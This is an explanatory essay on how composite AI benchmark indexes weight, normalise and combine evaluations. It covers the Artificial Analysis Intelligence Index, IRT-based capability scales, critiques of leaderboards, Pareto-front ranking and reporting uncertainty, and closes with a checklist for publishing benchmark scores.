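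Whichever of these methods is used, someone still has to decide what counts as a task. Suppose a composite gives four benchmarks a weight of 25% each. If its makers split one benchmark into separate reasoning and knowledge parts, the composite has five parts at 20% each, and the split benchmark counts for 40%. It now has twice the weight of any other benchmark, with no new questions. Including two benchmarks that test nearly the same skill also gives that skill extra weight. Fixing a weight for each category in advance prevents this, because a new benchmark then takes weight only from others in its category.

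### How a current index sets its weights

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category has a fixed weight of 25%. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis's methodology page, except for the last column, which is the weight divided by the number of tasks.

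| Evaluation | Category | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight (%) | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Knowledge work | 91 | 1 | 15 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Knowledge work | 657 | 1 | 5 | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | Knowledge work | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | Coding | 132 | 3 | 15 | 0.11 |
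| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Coding | 66 | 3 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | Science | 70 | 3 | 15 | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Science | 40 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts and false claims) | General | 3,000 | 1 | 15 | 0.005 |
| HLE-Diamond (hard questions) | General | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

One physics problem counts as much in the index as 25 HLE-Diamond questions or 50 AA-Omniscience questions. Weighting every item equally would instead give AA-Omniscience 58% of the index and the six smallest evaluations less than 10% combined. Neither set of weights is the correct one, but the published weights were chosen deliberately and readers can inspect them.

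The way the index converts scores to a common scale also affects how much each evaluation counts. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The index subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader, has a rating of 1,812, which becomes 65.6%. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 5 points on this evaluation and, at its official weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 index points at the same official weight.

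Artificial Analysis publishes much of its method, including prompts, temperatures, grading models, retry rules and a version history, but not the private test questions. Outsiders can check the arithmetic only approximately. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, computes the four category scores from the published parts. For Mistral Large 4 they are 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two totals can differ because the index freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model is added, while the published rating may change later.

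The published task counts also allow a rough estimate of uncertainty. The estimate treats each task as a single right-or-wrong attempt, uses Opus 5.5's published scores where they exist and 50%, the worst case, elsewhere, and multiplies each standard error by its weight in the index. Without AA-Briefcase, the 95% interval for the index is about 3 points either way, and the 110 science tasks account for about 60% of the variance. Repeated runs narrow the interval somewhat, while AA-Briefcase and the model judges widen it. At the launch of version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. A paired comparison could separate the models better, but it would need the results for each task.

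A one-point lead is also sensitive to the weights. Opus leads Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trails by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the overall gap by 1.2 points in Astra's favor, enough to erase a lead of exactly one point.

Version changes can matter more than either. Artificial Analysis issued nine numbered versions between January and November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a small August update that replaced several grading models raised scores slightly and left the order largely the same. The move from version 4.3 to version 5 dropped three evaluations and replaced or added others, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scores only 34% on the new Terminal-Bench-Science. The gap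 probably grew mostly because the tests changed, not because open models lost ground within a month. Raschka's gallery keeps the old and new scores in separate rankings for this reason.

### Why a single number is useful

A single number is quick to read and takes almost no extra work to publish once the tests are done. It also makes selective reporting harder. Six models each lead at least one of the nine evaluations in version 5, so without a total, the developer of any of them could truthfully advertise a first place. A total whose weights were fixed before the results came in leaves developers less to choose from, although they can still pick which index to quote.

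A composite can also compare models that took different tests. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average over whatever tests each model has taken would favour models that took easy ones. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a model similar to item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

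$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The researchers then tested whether the combined capability score predicts time horizons, which are measured outside the benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA's hardest subset alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but that figure is based on only about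 ten models.

The single scale fits less well where developers have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The overall score is a reasonable summary of general progress, but someone buying a coding assistant should look at the coding score.

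### What a single number hides

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used economics to compare what determines a model's leaderboard position with what makes the model valuable to a user. The position depends only on accuracy, and it changes only when one model overtakes another. Users benefit from any improvement in accuracy, but they have different needs and also care about speed, size, running costs, fairness and behaviour on unusual text. In the paper's example, a simple word-count model gets 78%, an older neural network 81% and the leader, a BERT-based model, 92%. Many users would be happy with a light model at 85%, but a team that builds one gets no recognition from the ranking.

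Their paper is an opinion piece and does not measure how much users' preferences differ. Current prices suggest that these differences matter. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 3 points less than Opus 5.5 on the index at about an eighth of the cost, $1.27 per task against $10.04. Opus at its lowest effort setting costs $0.98 per task and scores 35, 20 points below Sol. The top-ranked model is therefore a poor choice on a budget of about a dollar per task. The index still ranks by score alone, but Artificial Analysis publishes the cost beside the score, which is close to what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked leaderboards to do.

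The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of measure. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight main tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the order of the top three differed in almost 60 of the 70 cases. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so close scores and luck probably explain part of this variation, and the study did not separate luck from real differences in ability. Even so, a different but equally defensible choice of tasks would often have put another model first.

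*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) scores a subset of tasks by how well the resulting ranking matches the ranking on the full collection, with bootstrap intervals. Repeatedly adding the dataset least like those already chosen preserved the full ranking better than choosing at random, provided the descriptions of the datasets captured real differences between them. This helps an evaluator who can't run every test, but it takes the full collection as the standard, and its makers also had to choose what to include.

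The leaderboard for HotpotQA shows how much the criterion can matter even on a single task. Systems there must give an answer and also pick out the sentences that support it, which serve as an explanation. The official ranking uses joint F1, which combines the overlap of both parts with the references. For Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, 75 crowdworkers rated the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. The researchers also computed LocA, which measures whether the answer appears inside the sentences the system chose. These are the positions of the five best systems by joint F1 among the nine submitted systems that all three criteria rank:

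| System | Joint F1 | LocA | Usability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AMGN | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Longformer | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| S2G-large | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| HGN | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only the first place is secure. The reference answers and explanations, entered as an artificial system, came first on joint F1 but ninth on usability. Another artificial system, which gave the right answer and all the sentences as its explanation, scored only 0.12 on joint F1, but the crowdworkers rated it slightly above the references (0.86 against 0.83). Only five people rated each system, so small gaps between ratings may be chance. The drop from first to ninth is harder to attribute to chance, although the ratings of the middle systems are close together.

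A total can also hide that a ranking doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) cite a 149-team competition for AI agents. On its planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for 20 teams. On its execution track it was −0.13 for 13 teams, but with so few teams the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. Part of the problem on the planning track was that the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied. Patel and colleagues propose ranking systems partly by how stable their position is on new tasks. They have not yet fitted or tested their formula, and they list results that would count against it.

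### Other ways to combine or present results

The simplest alternative is to report several measures side by side. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project from 2022, reports accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Readers must then decide how much each measure matters, which may be hard when dozens of models differ on all seven. The measures also need updating as systems change. Patel and colleagues point out that HELM leaves out much that matters for agents, such as how well they use tools or reuse earlier work over a long conversation.

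Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest letting users set the weights and remove models that miss a requirement, such as a maximum size. If the parts are public, each user can then get a single number that fits their needs. But this brings back some room for selective reporting, because a company can look for the weights that put its own product first.

Schuff and colleagues avoid weights by ranking systems in Pareto fronts. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The evaluator removes that front and repeats the process on the remaining systems until every system has a rank. With the automatic scores, this sorted the 15 HotpotQA systems into seven fronts. With the six human measures it produced only three, and the first held eight systems, including one that gave random answers with correct supporting sentences. The method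 is fair to specialized systems, but a system can reach the first front by doing well on one measure and badly on the rest, and this becomes easier as measures are added.

The remaining approach keeps one number but gives more weight to informative items. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues proposed this in 2021, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, and applied item response theory to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. In the simplest version of the model, in which scores can range from 0 to 1, a system's estimated ability depends on its answers only through the sum

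$$T = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* is the item's separating power, as in Land and Bikel's formula. Suppose system A gets one item right that has an *a* of 2, system B gets two others right that each have an *a* of 0.8, and they do equally well on the rest. B has more right answers, but A has the higher *T* (2 against 1.6) and so ranks higher. Perhaps surprisingly, an item's difficulty doesn't affect this order as long as every system answers every item.

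Weighting by *a* reduces the influence of items with wrong answer keys, but the weights come from the tested systems' own results. If a new system has a real skill that the other strong systems lack, the items that test that skill will have low weights, and the system will gain little in the ranking. The weights also change whenever someone refits the model with more systems, which makes old and new scores harder to compare.

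### What evaluators publish about uncertainty

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, combines dozens of benchmarks, and Epoch AI's public data give lower and upper confidence bounds for each model's value. MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, gives one score for one prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen want it to report the distribution of scores over several prompts, or at least a measure of sensitivity to the prompt. They add that a user who tries a few instructions can gain up to 10 points with almost no effort, so the distribution would be useful to people choosing a model as well as to critics.

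Official guidance focuses on stating what an interval covers. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asks authors in its checklist whether they report error bars or similar statistics, and which source of variation the bars capture, such as the split or the random starting weights. Authors may answer no if they give a reason. The source matters because an error bar from five seeds gives little information about how a score would change on new items. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also leads to a requirement to state the source of variation for language models.

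### A short reporting list

Anyone who publishes a benchmark score can give readers most of what they need to judge it in six entries:

- **Split and version.** Name the version of the dataset and the exact division of items, and say which parts anyone used for tuning. For a composite, give the version of the index and its weights.
- **Subset scores.** Give the score and the number of items for each subset or task, so that readers can apply their own weights.
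- **Runs and seeds.** State how many times the system was trained or run, and report the average and spread of all the runs, not the best one.
- **Interval.** Say what the interval covers (new items, new runs or both) and what counts as one observation, such as a question, a document or a subject. For a claim that one system beats another, give the interval for the paired difference.
- **Harness.** Publish the prompt, option order, token limit, reasoning effort, extraction rule and judge model, along with the number of answers the program could not read.
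- **Item-level results.** Release one row per item and run for every system. Readers can then run paired tests, compute other averages and look for wrong answer keys. If the questions are hidden, the rows can use anonymous item numbers, though detailed results also tell developers more about the hidden test than a total does.
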